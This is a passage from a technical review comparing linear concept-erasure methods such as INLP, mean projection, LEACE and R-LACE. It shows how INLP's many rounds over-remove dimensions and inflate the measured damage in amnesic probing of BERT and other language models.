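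Jin and colleagues also tested a target that depends on two out of eight independent coordinates, removing one direction per round. Two rounds were enough when the coordinates were only rotated. They then stretched the space by a different factor along each of eight axes, with 50 random orientations at each of four strengths. Every run took eight rounds and removed all eight dimensions, as expected with eight distinct variances. Erasure that accounted for the covariance needed two rounds in every trial.

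In real networks, the variance of representations can differ greatly between directions. In two datasets of features from V-JEPA2, a video model, Jin and colleagues found that the largest variance was about 91,000 and 310,000 times the smallest. They erased the distinction between images where a hand touches an object and images where it does not, then measured how well a new probe could still rank the two kinds of image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the first dataset, the probe scored 0.83 after one ordinary projection and 0.59 after one that accounted for the covariance. The correction helped less on the second dataset, where the scores were 0.92 and 0.81. The covariance is an estimate, and these experiments used video features, not BERT.

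### Support vector machines look at the boundary

Elazar and colleagues used linear support vector machines for amnesic probing, not least squares. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, a support vector machine finds the one with the widest gap on either side. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that only the outermost points of each class affect where this boundary lies. Interior points can move without changing the boundary, although they strongly affect the class means.

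They illustrate this with two drawings of red and blue points. Each colour has the same outline in both drawings, so the support vector machine finds the same boundary and INLP projects the points in the same direction. In the first drawing, the points fill their outlines evenly, and the projection mixes the colours well. In the second, the points are spread unevenly, and a new classifier can still separate most of the red points from the blue ones. The projection guarantees only that any new classifier will misclassify at least one point.

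This led Haghighatkhah and colleagues to propose mean projection, which uses every point. On gender in GloVe word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same accuracy. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection removed two directions, and INLP needed 12 rounds for a similar result. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from INLP's use of a support vector machine, since a least-squares probe would probably have needed many rounds too.

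The boundary effect should also weaken as INLP proceeds. Points inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary influence a support vector machine, and more points fall into this group as the classes become harder to tell apart. With the squared hinge loss, the default in scikit-learn's *LinearSVC*, the penalty for such a point is its squared error. Once nearly all points are in this group, the support vector machine behaves like a regularised least-squares probe, and the argument about Σ⁻¹δ applies to it directly.

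### Every round removes a direction for every class

Suppose that after ten rounds on c-pos, the probe can detect only nouns. The loop continues because of the nouns, but each further round also removes directions for verbs, determiners and the other classes, which the probe can no longer predict.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of what outsiders can infer from representations that language models export, the sensitive attribute has five classes, so linear guarding requires removing at most four dimensions. INLP was set to stop early if the classifier's accuracy came within 0.3 percentage points of the 20% expected by chance. That never happened, so INLP ran for all 20 rounds and removed 100 dimensions. Removing the directions of a single classifier took out five dimensions.

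### Late rounds fit noise

INLP estimates each direction from a finite sample, and the class means in a sample differ slightly even when the true means are equal. With 100,000 independent tokens in two equal classes, and 768 coordinates of variance 1, chance alone makes the sample means differ by about 0.18. If earlier rounds have reduced the true difference to 0.1, a classifier can still reach 52% accuracy, but the sample difference points about 60 degrees away from the true one. Projecting out the sample difference leaves most of the true difference, so INLP continues and removes more directions that are mostly noise.

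Jin and colleagues measured this effect separately from the effect of unequal variances. They generated data with 1,024 independent coordinates of equal variance and a label that depended only on the first, so that δ and Σ⁻¹δ had the same direction. When they estimated the mean difference from 100 examples and projected it out, a fresh probe still scored 0.88 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. With 8,000 examples, the score fell to 0.57. This test used a mean projection, so small samples are a problem for INLP's successors too.

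Too little data can also add rounds. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained probes to predict an angle from data where one round should have been enough. With 500 examples, a second probe passed their test in 9 of 20 runs, so the procedure continued. With 1,000 examples or more, no second probe passed.

The late rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors look similar to removing random directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tracked the correlation between word-vector distances and human judgments of similarity. It rose from 0.373 to 0.489 over 35 rounds, mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already almost undetectable. When they kept the first eight rounds and replaced the other 27 with projections along random directions, the correlation averaged 0.486 over 500 repetitions, almost the same as with INLP.

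### The number of rounds depends on chance

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed four more rounds than Elazar and colleagues for non-masked f-pos, a difference they attributed to chance factors such as initial weights. Masked f-pos took five more rounds than in the original experiments. The differences for dep were smaller, with one more round in the non-masked setting and two fewer in the masked setting.

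A support vector machine with a standard penalty on its weights has a single best solution, which full training would reach from any starting point. If the initial weights affect the result, training probably stopped before the probes reached that solution. A small difference in an early probe then affects every later probe, because each one trains on data that the earlier ones have changed.

We can't tell from comparing the two groups how much of the gap comes from seeds alone. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues publish one run per experiment and report that repeated runs gave similar results. Jin and colleagues varied the seed more systematically, in a version of the angle experiment that mixes noise into the signal. With 4,000 examples, 20 runs took between 3 and 8 rounds, and two were stopped by the 8-round limit. Unlike the INLP code, their procedure multiplies the projections together as it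 goes, so later probes can return to directions that earlier rounds partly removed. The number of rounds may therefore vary less between INLP runs.

### The many-directions hypothesis

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al.), which introduced INLP, originally presented the many rounds as a discovery about representations. It states that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace.

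Ravfogel and colleagues also compared INLP with an earlier method, which identified gender by hand from differences between pairs of word vectors such as "he" and "she". After ten of these directions were removed, a linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. They concluded that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. The experiment shows that learned directions work better than hand-picked ones, but not that ten are necessary, because it did not test removing the difference between the class means.

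The R-LACE project began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of both papers, has said the group was very surprised that a single direction could be enough where INLP needed many. The 2022 paper explicitly revises the earlier hypothesis and explains that it arose because many perpendicular classifiers can each approximately separate the classes.

Many perpendicular classifiers can succeed even when removing one direction is enough, because any direction that is not perpendicular to δ, the difference between the class means, predicts the label to some extent. If δ = (1, 1, …, 1) in a space of 300 dimensions, each of the 300 coordinates is a weak predictor, and all 300 are perpendicular to one another. Yet projecting out δ alone makes the class means equal on every coordinate. The number of perpendicular classifiers that succeed is therefore not a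 reliable measure of how many directions a concept needs.

Jin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of video models in which Joseph, Garrido and colleagues count how many perpendicular probes succeed before accuracy falls to chance. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues interpret tens of directions as evidence that the model distributes a physical variable widely. Jin and colleagues do not dispute the study's other evidence, such as its steering experiments. They recommend that anyone who reports such a count also report the probe, its regularisation, the sample, the stopping rule and the way of measuring distances, since each can change the number.

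## What unrelated information is lost with the extra dimensions?

Removing surplus dimensions can destroy unrelated information in two ways. *Generic* loss results from having fewer dimensions, regardless of which were removed. *Directed* loss occurs when the probe relies on features that merely correlate with the concept, so the projection removes more of those features than of others.

Suppose the representations hold some feature along a unit vector u, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions. The projection then removes a share ‖Qᵀu‖² of the feature, between 0 and 1. In a space of d dimensions, the shares removed from d perpendicular features add up to r, the number of dimensions removed. If the removed directions are random, each feature loses r/d on average, which is 12% for 35 of 300 dimensions and a third for 100 of 300. A feature that correlates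 with the concept can lose far more.

### Nearest neighbours of word vectors

Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from the GloVe vectors of the 150,000 most common words in two ways, with 35 rounds of INLP and with a single mean projection. They took 40 words that INLP's developers had drawn at random and listed each word's three nearest neighbours before and after each edit. An edit that affected only gender should not change the neighbours of a word like "couch".

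Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43. INLP changed the neighbours of "couch" from "sofa", "sitting" and "bed" to "sofa", "couches" and "loveseat". For "initial", it added two misspellings of the word, "intial" and "inital". Mean projection left both lists unchanged.

The same test on 22 given names, where removing gender ought to change something, showed that mean projection changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. Of the 24 new neighbours after mean projection, 14 were other given names, five of them of the opposite gender. After INLP, 46 of the 56 were not ordinary given names. For example, "robert" lost "richard", "william" and "james" and gained "pattinson" and "mccammon", the surnames of particular Roberts. INLP seems to have removed much of what first-name vectors have in common. This may be a directed loss, since many strongly gendered words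 are probably names, and a probe can then use "is a first name" as a clue.

The count gives every change of neighbour the same weight, even when the distances barely shifted, and some changes are arguably improvements. It shows that INLP disturbed the space far more than removing gender required, but not whether the disturbance would harm performance on a task.

### Why a rising similarity score is a side effect

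INLP appeared to improve the vectors on standard tests of word similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used rank correlation to compare distances between vectors with human judgments from SimLex-999, a set of 999 rated word pairs. They followed 8 rounds of INLP with 27 random projections, and also tried random projections alone and after a mean projection, with 500 repetitions of each.

| Edit to the GloVe vectors | SimLex-999 correlation |
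|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| One mean projection | 0.385 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 (average) |
| One mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 (average) |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 (average) |

Scores on three other similarity tests also rose after INLP and barely changed after mean projection. On the similarity part of WordSim-353, for example, the correlation was 0.695 before either method, 0.799 after INLP and 0.690 after mean projection.

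*Null It Out* suggested that word vectors contain a gender component that human similarity judgments ignore, so removing it brings the vectors' similarities closer to those judgments. The random projections count against this explanation, because removing random directions alone produced nearly two thirds of the rise in the SimLex score. After one mean projection had made gender linearly undetectable, removing random directions brought the score to within about 0.01 of INLP's. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found only 62 SimLex pairs in which either word has an explicitly gendered meaning. INLP's extra rounds did not remove more of the nonlinear traces of gender either, since a small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, compared with 81.6% after mean projection.

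Losing information can raise the score on a word-similarity test because the score depends on the angles between vectors. Suppose two words have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the large first coordinate reflects something like how common a word is and the second reflects its meaning. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so the words look almost identical. Deleting the first coordinate changes the cosine to −1. The angle now reflects only meaning, even though the vectors hold less information. The random directions in the experiment tended to be ones along which the vectors vary most, which makes this effect more likely.

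Such an improvement is as misleading as a loss if an experiment attributes every change to the deleted concept. Someone who saw only the first and third rows of the table could conclude that gender information had been distorting the similarities measured from the vectors. In a task with several components, such a gain could also offset real damage and make the total effect look small.

The comparison with random directions is inexact because it matches the number of rounds instead of the number of dimensions removed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues relate the rise in SimLex scores to INLP's accuracy on three classes (male, female and neutral). With three classes, a round can remove up to three directions, so 35 rounds may remove considerably more than 35 random projections. This could account for part of the remaining gap.

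The SimLex correlation does not always rise, either. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, also removed gender from GloVe vectors, and the correlation fell slightly after INLP, from 0.400 to 0.389. They used a different correlation measure and stopped when a linear classifier could no longer detect gender. R-LACE lowered the score by the same amount.

Tests of gender bias show that late INLP rounds can have erratic effects even on the target concept. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, for example, whether science words lie closer to male names and art words to female names. A score of zero means no difference. For science and art, the score was 0.467 originally, 0.110 after mean projection and −0.310 after 35 rounds of INLP, a bias in the opposite direction. On all three versions of the test, INLP's scores dropped to about the level of mean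 projection within two to four rounds, rose, then fell sharply between rounds 20 and 25. Random projections after a mean projection gave broadly similar final averages, though the science score stayed near zero. Random projections on the original vectors mostly raised the scores slightly, so the similar result depended on removing gender first. WEAT uses small word lists and can be unstable, which makes these swings hard to interpret in detail.

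### Predicting professions from biographies

Distances can change without worsening performance on a task. Ravfogel and colleagues tested performance directly on the biographies they had used to compare INLP and R-LACE. After removing gender from the 300-dimensional BERT vectors, they trained a new linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Because the new classifier can adapt to the edited vectors, a fall in accuracy means that the vectors have lost linearly usable information about professions.

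| Edit to the frozen BERT vectors | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| R-LACE, 100 dimensions | 52.77% | 77.28% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time, so three of the edits hide gender about equally well. R-LACE does this by removing only one dimension, which lowers profession accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, while INLP lowers it by 7.20 points. Almost all of INLP's damage is therefore unnecessary for hiding gender from a linear classifier.

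The last row shows that the choice of directions matters as well as their number. R-LACE and INLP both removed 100 dimensions, but INLP's score fell by another 5.34 points. This is probably because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so the directions INLP removes for predicting gender often help to predict profession too. R-LACE needs to remove only one direction to defeat the gender classifier, so its objective barely constrains the choice of the other 99. Removing those 99 lowered the score by 1.58 points, which roughly indicates the generic loss, although they were not a random sample.

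Iskander and colleagues repeated the comparison without first reducing the vectors to 300 dimensions, and averaged five runs. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.89% to 75.65% after INLP and to 79.77% after R-LACE. With RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, it fell from 79.08% to 76.75% after INLP and to 78.57% after R-LACE. They also removed information about the writers' dialect, a proxy for race, from representations of tweets. Sentiment accuracy fell from 73.89% to 69.59% after INLP and to 72.98% after R-LACE. They suggest that INLP does worse because each step lowers the rank of the representations. The 100-dimensional R-LACE result indicates that rank is only part of the explanation.

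Haghighatkhah and colleagues found smaller differences on the same kind of biographies. They computed one mean projection for each of 28 occupations and compared the result with INLP. On BERT vectors, profession accuracy was 75.2% with the mean projections and 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP. On FastText vectors, which average the vectors of a biography's words, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.6% with the mean projections and to 73.6% with INLP. The size of the loss therefore depends on the set-up, and removing hundreds of surplus directions does not always lower accuracy by several points.

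How much is lost also depends on how the model was trained. When Ravfogel and colleagues first trained BERT itself to predict professions, removing 100 dimensions with INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%. A linear classifier needs at most 27 directions to tell 28 professions apart. Training on the task probably makes those directions so prominent that enough information about professions remains after the removal. A model that has only been pretrained has had no such training, and predicting words from a large vocabulary leaves it fewer dimensions to spare.

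### Why a probe uses features it does not need

The biographies suggest that directed loss occurs but do not show how. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on unrelated features even when they do not improve its accuracy. The paper divides the representation into z = [zₘ, zₚ], where the features in zₚ change when the concept changes and those in zₘ serve the model's main task.

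Their probe is a *max-margin* classifier, an idealised support vector machine. The margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. The lemma makes these assumptions:

- The encoder is frozen, its representations are centred on zero, and the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates.
- A linear classifier that uses only zₚ can label every training point correctly.
- On the points nearest the boundary of the best such classifier, some linear function of zₘ also predicts the concept correctly.

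Under these conditions, the max-margin probe always gives some weight to zₘ. The proof starts from the best classifier that uses only zₚ, with weights w scaled so that the nearest points score 1, counting a score as positive when it is on the correct side. Now tilt the weights by a small angle t towards zₘ, keeping their total length the same. The score of a nearest point becomes

cos t + ‖w‖β sin t ≈ 1 + ‖w‖βt − t²/2,

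where β is positive because zₘ points the right way for these points. The gain is proportional to t and the loss only to t², so a small enough tilt raises the score above 1. All other points started above 1, and a small tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, and the training method prefers it.

Four points, written as (task feature, concept feature), are enough to show this. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and absent at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of the second coordinate identifies the concept perfectly, with a margin of 1. The sign of the task feature doesn't predict the concept, since it agrees on two points and disagrees on the other two. But it agrees on the two points nearest the boundary, so the max-margin probe weights both coordinates equally, w = (1, 1), which widens the margin to √2, about 1.41.

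### Mixing and collapse

Kumar and colleagues' theorem describes what INLP does with such a probe. If the probe uses both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them. In the four-point example, it replaces a task feature m and a concept feature p with

((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2).

A task classifier that used only the first coordinate, and so ignored the concept, now depends on the concept. For a new point with m = 1 and p = 3, the first coordinate changes from 1 to −1, which flips the classifier's prediction. If the probe uses only task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched, and no later projection can restore the information it removed.

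In this example, the class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection would delete the second coordinate and leave the task feature intact. INLP's first round leaves the concept detectable, so its second round deletes the one remaining dimension.

The theorem also applies when INLP runs for many iterations. Each projection reduces the squared length of a representation z by (w·z)²/‖w‖², so enough new directions shrink every vector to zero. This does not depend on any correlation, since random directions would eventually have the same effect. It is the extreme case of generic loss, and INLP appears to have reached it in Elazar and colleagues' masked run on dependency labels.

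INLP's stopping rule can cause directed loss even if the first probe is perfect. Suppose the task label and the concept label are each +1 or −1, equally often, and agree in 80% of cases. The representation is the vector (task label, concept label). The best probe uses only the concept coordinate, so the first round removes only that coordinate. The task coordinate still predicts the concept with 80% accuracy, so INLP continues and removes it too. Mean projection instead removes the direction (0.6, 1), which leaves a value proportional to the task label minus 0.6 times the concept label. This value has the same mean for both concept classes, and the task is still solvable because the value always has the same sign as the task label.

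### Experiments on classifiers that ignore the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. Each classifier's training examples all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help. Removing only the concept should therefore barely change accuracy, and any large fall must be collateral damage.

They used three real datasets with RoBERTa, which they first trained on each task:

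- In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to detect whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never".
- In Twitter-PAN16, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task was to classify a tweet's sentiment, and the concept was the author's race.

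In a fourth, artificial dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains a number word, and the concept was the sentence's length. For each dataset, Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data they gave to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They kept the task classifier fixed throughout. Amnesic probing likewise keeps BERT's output layer fixed in its main experiments.

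On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the task classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the artificial dataset, accuracy eventually fell to 50% in every case, but it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The drop to 50% even without correlation fits the theorem's prediction for long runs. The differences between levels of correlation are better evidence of directed loss, because INLP removes one direction per round regardless of the correlation.

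Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the artificial data, Kumar and colleagues added or removed the concept in the text and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. With 80% agreement between the labels, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at the seventh projection. By then, changing the concept shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. INLP had made a classifier that previously ignored sentence length depend on it, as expected from the mixing result.

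Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly report that these classifiers use the concept. This is correct if the experiment measures only the fall in accuracy. They propose checking that any removal method does not turn a classifier that ignores a concept into one that uses it.

### How far the argument applies to BERT

Some of the lemma's assumptions are unrealistic for BERT, but several of them make the probe's task easier. Kumar and colleagues assume that part of speech and other information occupy separate coordinates, to give the probe the best chance of finding only the concept. BERT mixes these features, which is unlikely to help the probe. The second assumption, that the probe classifies all 100,000 training tokens correctly, is also unlikely to hold. If the probe misclassifies some tokens, it is even more likely to use correlated features, because they can improve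 its accuracy.

The assumption about correlation is plausible for language. For example, determiners are few and very frequent, and adverbs often end in "-ly". The lemma requires such a clue to work only for the points nearest the boundary, but it must work for all of them, which is a strict condition in a large dataset. The exact max-margin result also does not carry over to Elazar and colleagues' support vector machines, which tolerate some errors. Least-squares probes, however, use irrelevant features to cancel noise even without perfect separation.

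The distinction between concept features and task features is harder to apply to part of speech in BERT. Kumar and colleagues define a feature as part of the concept if changing the concept changes the feature. Changing a token from a verb to a noun usually means choosing a different word, with a different meaning and frequency, so much of what BERT needs to predict words would count as part of the concept. There is also no obvious way to train a language model that ignores part of speech, so the test with a known answer of zero has no direct equivalent.

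The lemma shows only that the weight on correlated features is not zero, so the weight could be tiny. The experiments show large effects, but only for binary concepts and binary classifiers. They show that INLP can produce a large drop even when the model does not use the concept, but a correction factor for part of speech in BERT would require measurements on BERT's own word predictions.

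## Does overremoval inflate the damage measured in amnesic probing?

Overremoval greatly inflates the damage measured in amnesic probing. In the most direct comparison, removing coarse part of speech from BERT's non-masked representations with INLP lowers word-prediction accuracy by 21 percentage points. Mean projection lowers it by 7 points and LEACE by 4. BERT still depends on part of speech, but much less than the INLP results suggested.

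### The original losses

Elazar and colleagues found that using INLP to remove coarse part-of-speech information (c-pos) lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92% in the non-masked setting and from 56.98% to 33.28% in the masked setting. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech (f-pos) or dependency-label (dep) information lowered accuracy to below 13% in both settings. Removing named-entity information lowered it by 10.9 points in the non-masked setting and 9.3 points in the masked setting. They concluded that BERT relies on dependency labels, part of speech and named entities to predict words.

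The results for f-pos and dep are close to the 4.67% that remains when INLP removes every dimension, as it seems to have done for masked dep. Scores of 6% or 7% therefore indicate that little usable information of any kind remained, so they cannot show which property matters more.

Overremoval sometimes causes little damage. INLP removed dozens of surplus directions for phrase boundaries, yet accuracy rose slightly in the non-masked setting and fell by at most 1.5 points in the masked setting. Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT's output layer does not use phrase boundaries. Overremoval usually exaggerates damage, so it is unlikely to explain such a small effect. However, Barez and colleagues caution that a model may keep its performance by using a redundant copy of the information or another pathway.

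The 60-round runs on single word classes also suggest that removing a few dozen surplus directions does little harm to BERT's word predictions. In the masked setting, removing the distinction between nouns and all other words lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the same removal for verbs lowered it by 1.4. The largest drop was 5.9 points, for determiners. The large losses come from runs that removed hundreds of directions.

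### The same properties removed with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They used the original data splits for dep, f-pos and c-pos and tested word prediction on 47,095 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each edit, with the 2021 results for comparison.

| Setting and property | Before | INLP (2021) | INLP (2025) | Mean projection | LEACE |
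|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-masked dep | 94.12 | 7.05 | 8.74 | 79.49 | 86.82 |
| Non-masked f-pos | 94.12 | 12.31 | 14.60 | 65.39 | 70.96 |
| Non-masked c-pos | 94.12 | 61.92 | 72.95 | 86.87 | 90.18 |
| Masked dep | 56.98 | 4.67 | 16.96 | 44.61 | 48.20 |
| Masked f-pos | 56.98 | 6.01 | 13.94 | 34.20 | 37.60 |
| Masked c-pos | 56.98 | 33.28 | 33.29 | 48.56 | 50.44 |

In every row, INLP does the most damage and LEACE the least. For c-pos, the loss with INLP is 5.4 times the loss with LEACE in the non-masked setting and 3.6 times in the masked setting. It is nearly three times the loss with mean projection in both settings. The ratio between INLP and LEACE is highest for non-masked dep, where the loss is 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

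The KL divergence gives the same order. For non-masked c-pos it is 1.99 after INLP, 0.49 after mean projection and 0.19 after LEACE.

The choice of method also changes which property seems most important. In the non-masked setting, INLP does more damage removing dep than removing f-pos. With LEACE, removing f-pos causes a 23-point loss, three times the loss from removing dep. In the masked setting, the LEACE losses for dep and c-pos are only about two points apart, at 8.8 and 6.5.

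The c-pos probe results are evidence against the idea that the smaller edits do less damage because they leave more of the property behind. In the non-masked setting, a new probe reached 33.91% accuracy after INLP, slightly above the majority-class baseline, but only 24.06% after mean projection and 25.87% after LEACE. The probe thus recovered part of speech no better after mean projection than after INLP, even though mean projection did only about a third of the damage.

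The objection has more force for the other two properties, non-masked dep and f-pos. After either of the smaller edits, a new probe still scored about three points above the majority-class baseline, whereas after INLP it scored below the baseline. Some of the gap may therefore come from incomplete removal, but three points of probe accuracy are unlikely to account for most of a gap of 50 points or more in word prediction.

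The study covers only one model, and only three of the six original properties because the data for the other three were not available. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little from the missing properties because INLP had given no clear results for them. That fits phrase boundaries but not named entities, whose removal had lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 points. It remains unclear whether a smaller edit would reduce that loss.

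They also published only one run of each experiment. This matters most for INLP, whose results depend partly on chance. The two INLP results for non-masked c-pos differ by 11 points, nearly three times the loss with LEACE. The 2021 run took 22 rounds and the 2025 run stopped at 20. In the masked setting, both runs took 20 rounds and their results differ by 0.01 points. The number of rounds may explain much of the variation, but two pairs of runs are too few to confirm this.

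### Determiners suffer under every method, nouns mainly under INLP

If a loss in word prediction comes from losing part-of-speech information, it should be greatest where knowing the part of speech helps most. Knowing that the next word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, such as "the", "a" and "this", while knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands.

Elazar and colleagues found this pattern in the masked setting after removing c-pos with INLP. Accuracy fell by 66 points on determiners and 74 on conjunctions, but by only 9 on nouns and 12 on verbs. BERT also predicted content words where function words belonged, replacing "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" in two of the sentences they inspected. They ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs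 before the removal and 3,982 after it.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down the results in the same way for all three methods. The table shows accuracy before removal and the loss in percentage points, where negative numbers are gains.

| Word class | Before (%) | Loss, INLP | Loss, mean projection | Loss, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | 88.24 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
| Conjunctions | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
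| Particles | 100.00 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Punctuation | 74.47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 |
| Adpositions | 56.52 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Nouns | 53.85 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verbs | 42.31 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BERT loses most of its accuracy on determiners and conjunctions whichever method removes part-of-speech information. Its accuracy on nouns, verbs, adpositions and punctuation falls mainly under INLP. One would expect this pattern if INLP combined a specific effect on function words with broader damage to BERT's ability to identify words.

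The samples behind these percentages seem to be very small. The smallest counts that fit them are 34 determiners, 5 conjunctions, 117 nouns and 52 verbs, out of about 330 tokens. If these counts are right, determiners make up about a third of the words that BERT no longer predicts correctly after INLP, about two thirds after mean projection, and 85% of the net loss after LEACE. The breakdown probably comes from the masked setting, because the accuracies before removal are far too low for the non-masked one.

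There are only five conjunctions, so a single word changes the result by 20 points, and the zero loss on nine particles is hardly more reliable. Particles had lost 78 points in the larger INLP analysis, so predicting them may well depend on part of speech too. The results for determiners and nouns are based on more words and agree with the 2021 breakdown.

### The layer that seems to matter most

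The edits described so far apply to the final representations, just before the output layer. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, accuracy and loss changed only mildly up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Overremoval can therefore affect conclusions about both where and how much a model uses a concept.

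Elazar and colleagues had already located the peak at layer 11 with INLP. They plotted the difference between INLP and the random-direction control rather than the raw damage. For non-masked c-pos, this difference peaked at 41 points at layer 11. The random control in the later replication removed only 18 directions, which matched LEACE but not INLP's nominal count of 360. Generic damage from losing so many dimensions may be greatest in the middle of the network, and damage specific to part of speech near the top. This would reconcile the two results, although the studies also used different tag sets and stopping rules.

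BERT may use part of speech in earlier layers even though the damage peaks at layer 11. After editing one layer with INLP, Elazar and colleagues trained new probes on all the later ones. When they edited any of the first seven layers, the new probes recovered c-pos to within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. When they edited higher layers, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal. BERT can apparently rebuild the property if enough layers remain, so removing it early may do little harm even if the model normally uses it there.

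The result also depends on whether the input is masked. With masked input, the control-adjusted damage for c-pos was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. The LEACE replication used only non-masked input, so its finding about layer 11 does not apply to BERT's usual task of filling in masked words.

Probing would lead to yet another answer, since part of speech is easiest to read at layers before the one where LEACE does the most damage. Jiang found a similar mismatch in fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba models, where removal never did the most harm at the most readable layer.

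### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues tried to stop models from rebuilding part of speech by removing it at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. It works through the network from bottom to top:

1. Fit LEACE on the vectors that enter the first layer, and apply it to them.
2. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the vectors that enter the next layer, apply it, and continue to the top.

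When several layers are edited, the order of fitting matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so edits fitted separately on the unmodified model could miss part of the concept. Belrose and colleagues consider INLP unusable for editing layers in sequence because its damage would accumulate until the model produced gibberish.

They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models that predict each token from the preceding text, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. They fit the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on about 4.2 million more. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions as LEACE but does not adjust for correlations between features.

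The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without using the context.

| Model | Before | After LEACE | After SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
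| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL does more damage than LEACE in every model. In LLaMA-7B, SAL raises the loss by 2.55 bits per byte, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech. They also take the LEACE results as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on part of speech, because removing random subspaces of the same rank had little effect.

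A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still match the frequency baseline by predicting common tokens. Yet after LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than this baseline. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss exceeds it by 0.91 bits per byte, almost a third of the total increase. At least that much of the increase probably comes from the edits disrupting the model's computations rather than from the loss of part-of-speech information. After SAL, all seven models do worse than the baseline. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, but a sequence of such edits may still do considerable damage.

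### Damage without overremoval

SAL and LEACE remove the same number of dimensions, so overremoval can't explain why SAL does more damage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections erase the same directions but send the points to different subspaces, new linear classifiers trained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided the training uses no regularisation and has a unique best solution. SAL and LEACE therefore preserve the same linear information but put it in different subspaces, which matters when the rest of the model stays frozen.

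In the earlier example with coordinates (a, a + z), the edit should remove z and keep a. Mean projection leaves (a, 0), while LEACE leaves (a, a). A new classifier can read a from the first coordinate in both cases. But a frozen output layer that reads only the second coordinate receives a after LEACE and zero after mean projection, even though mean projection kept a in the first coordinate.

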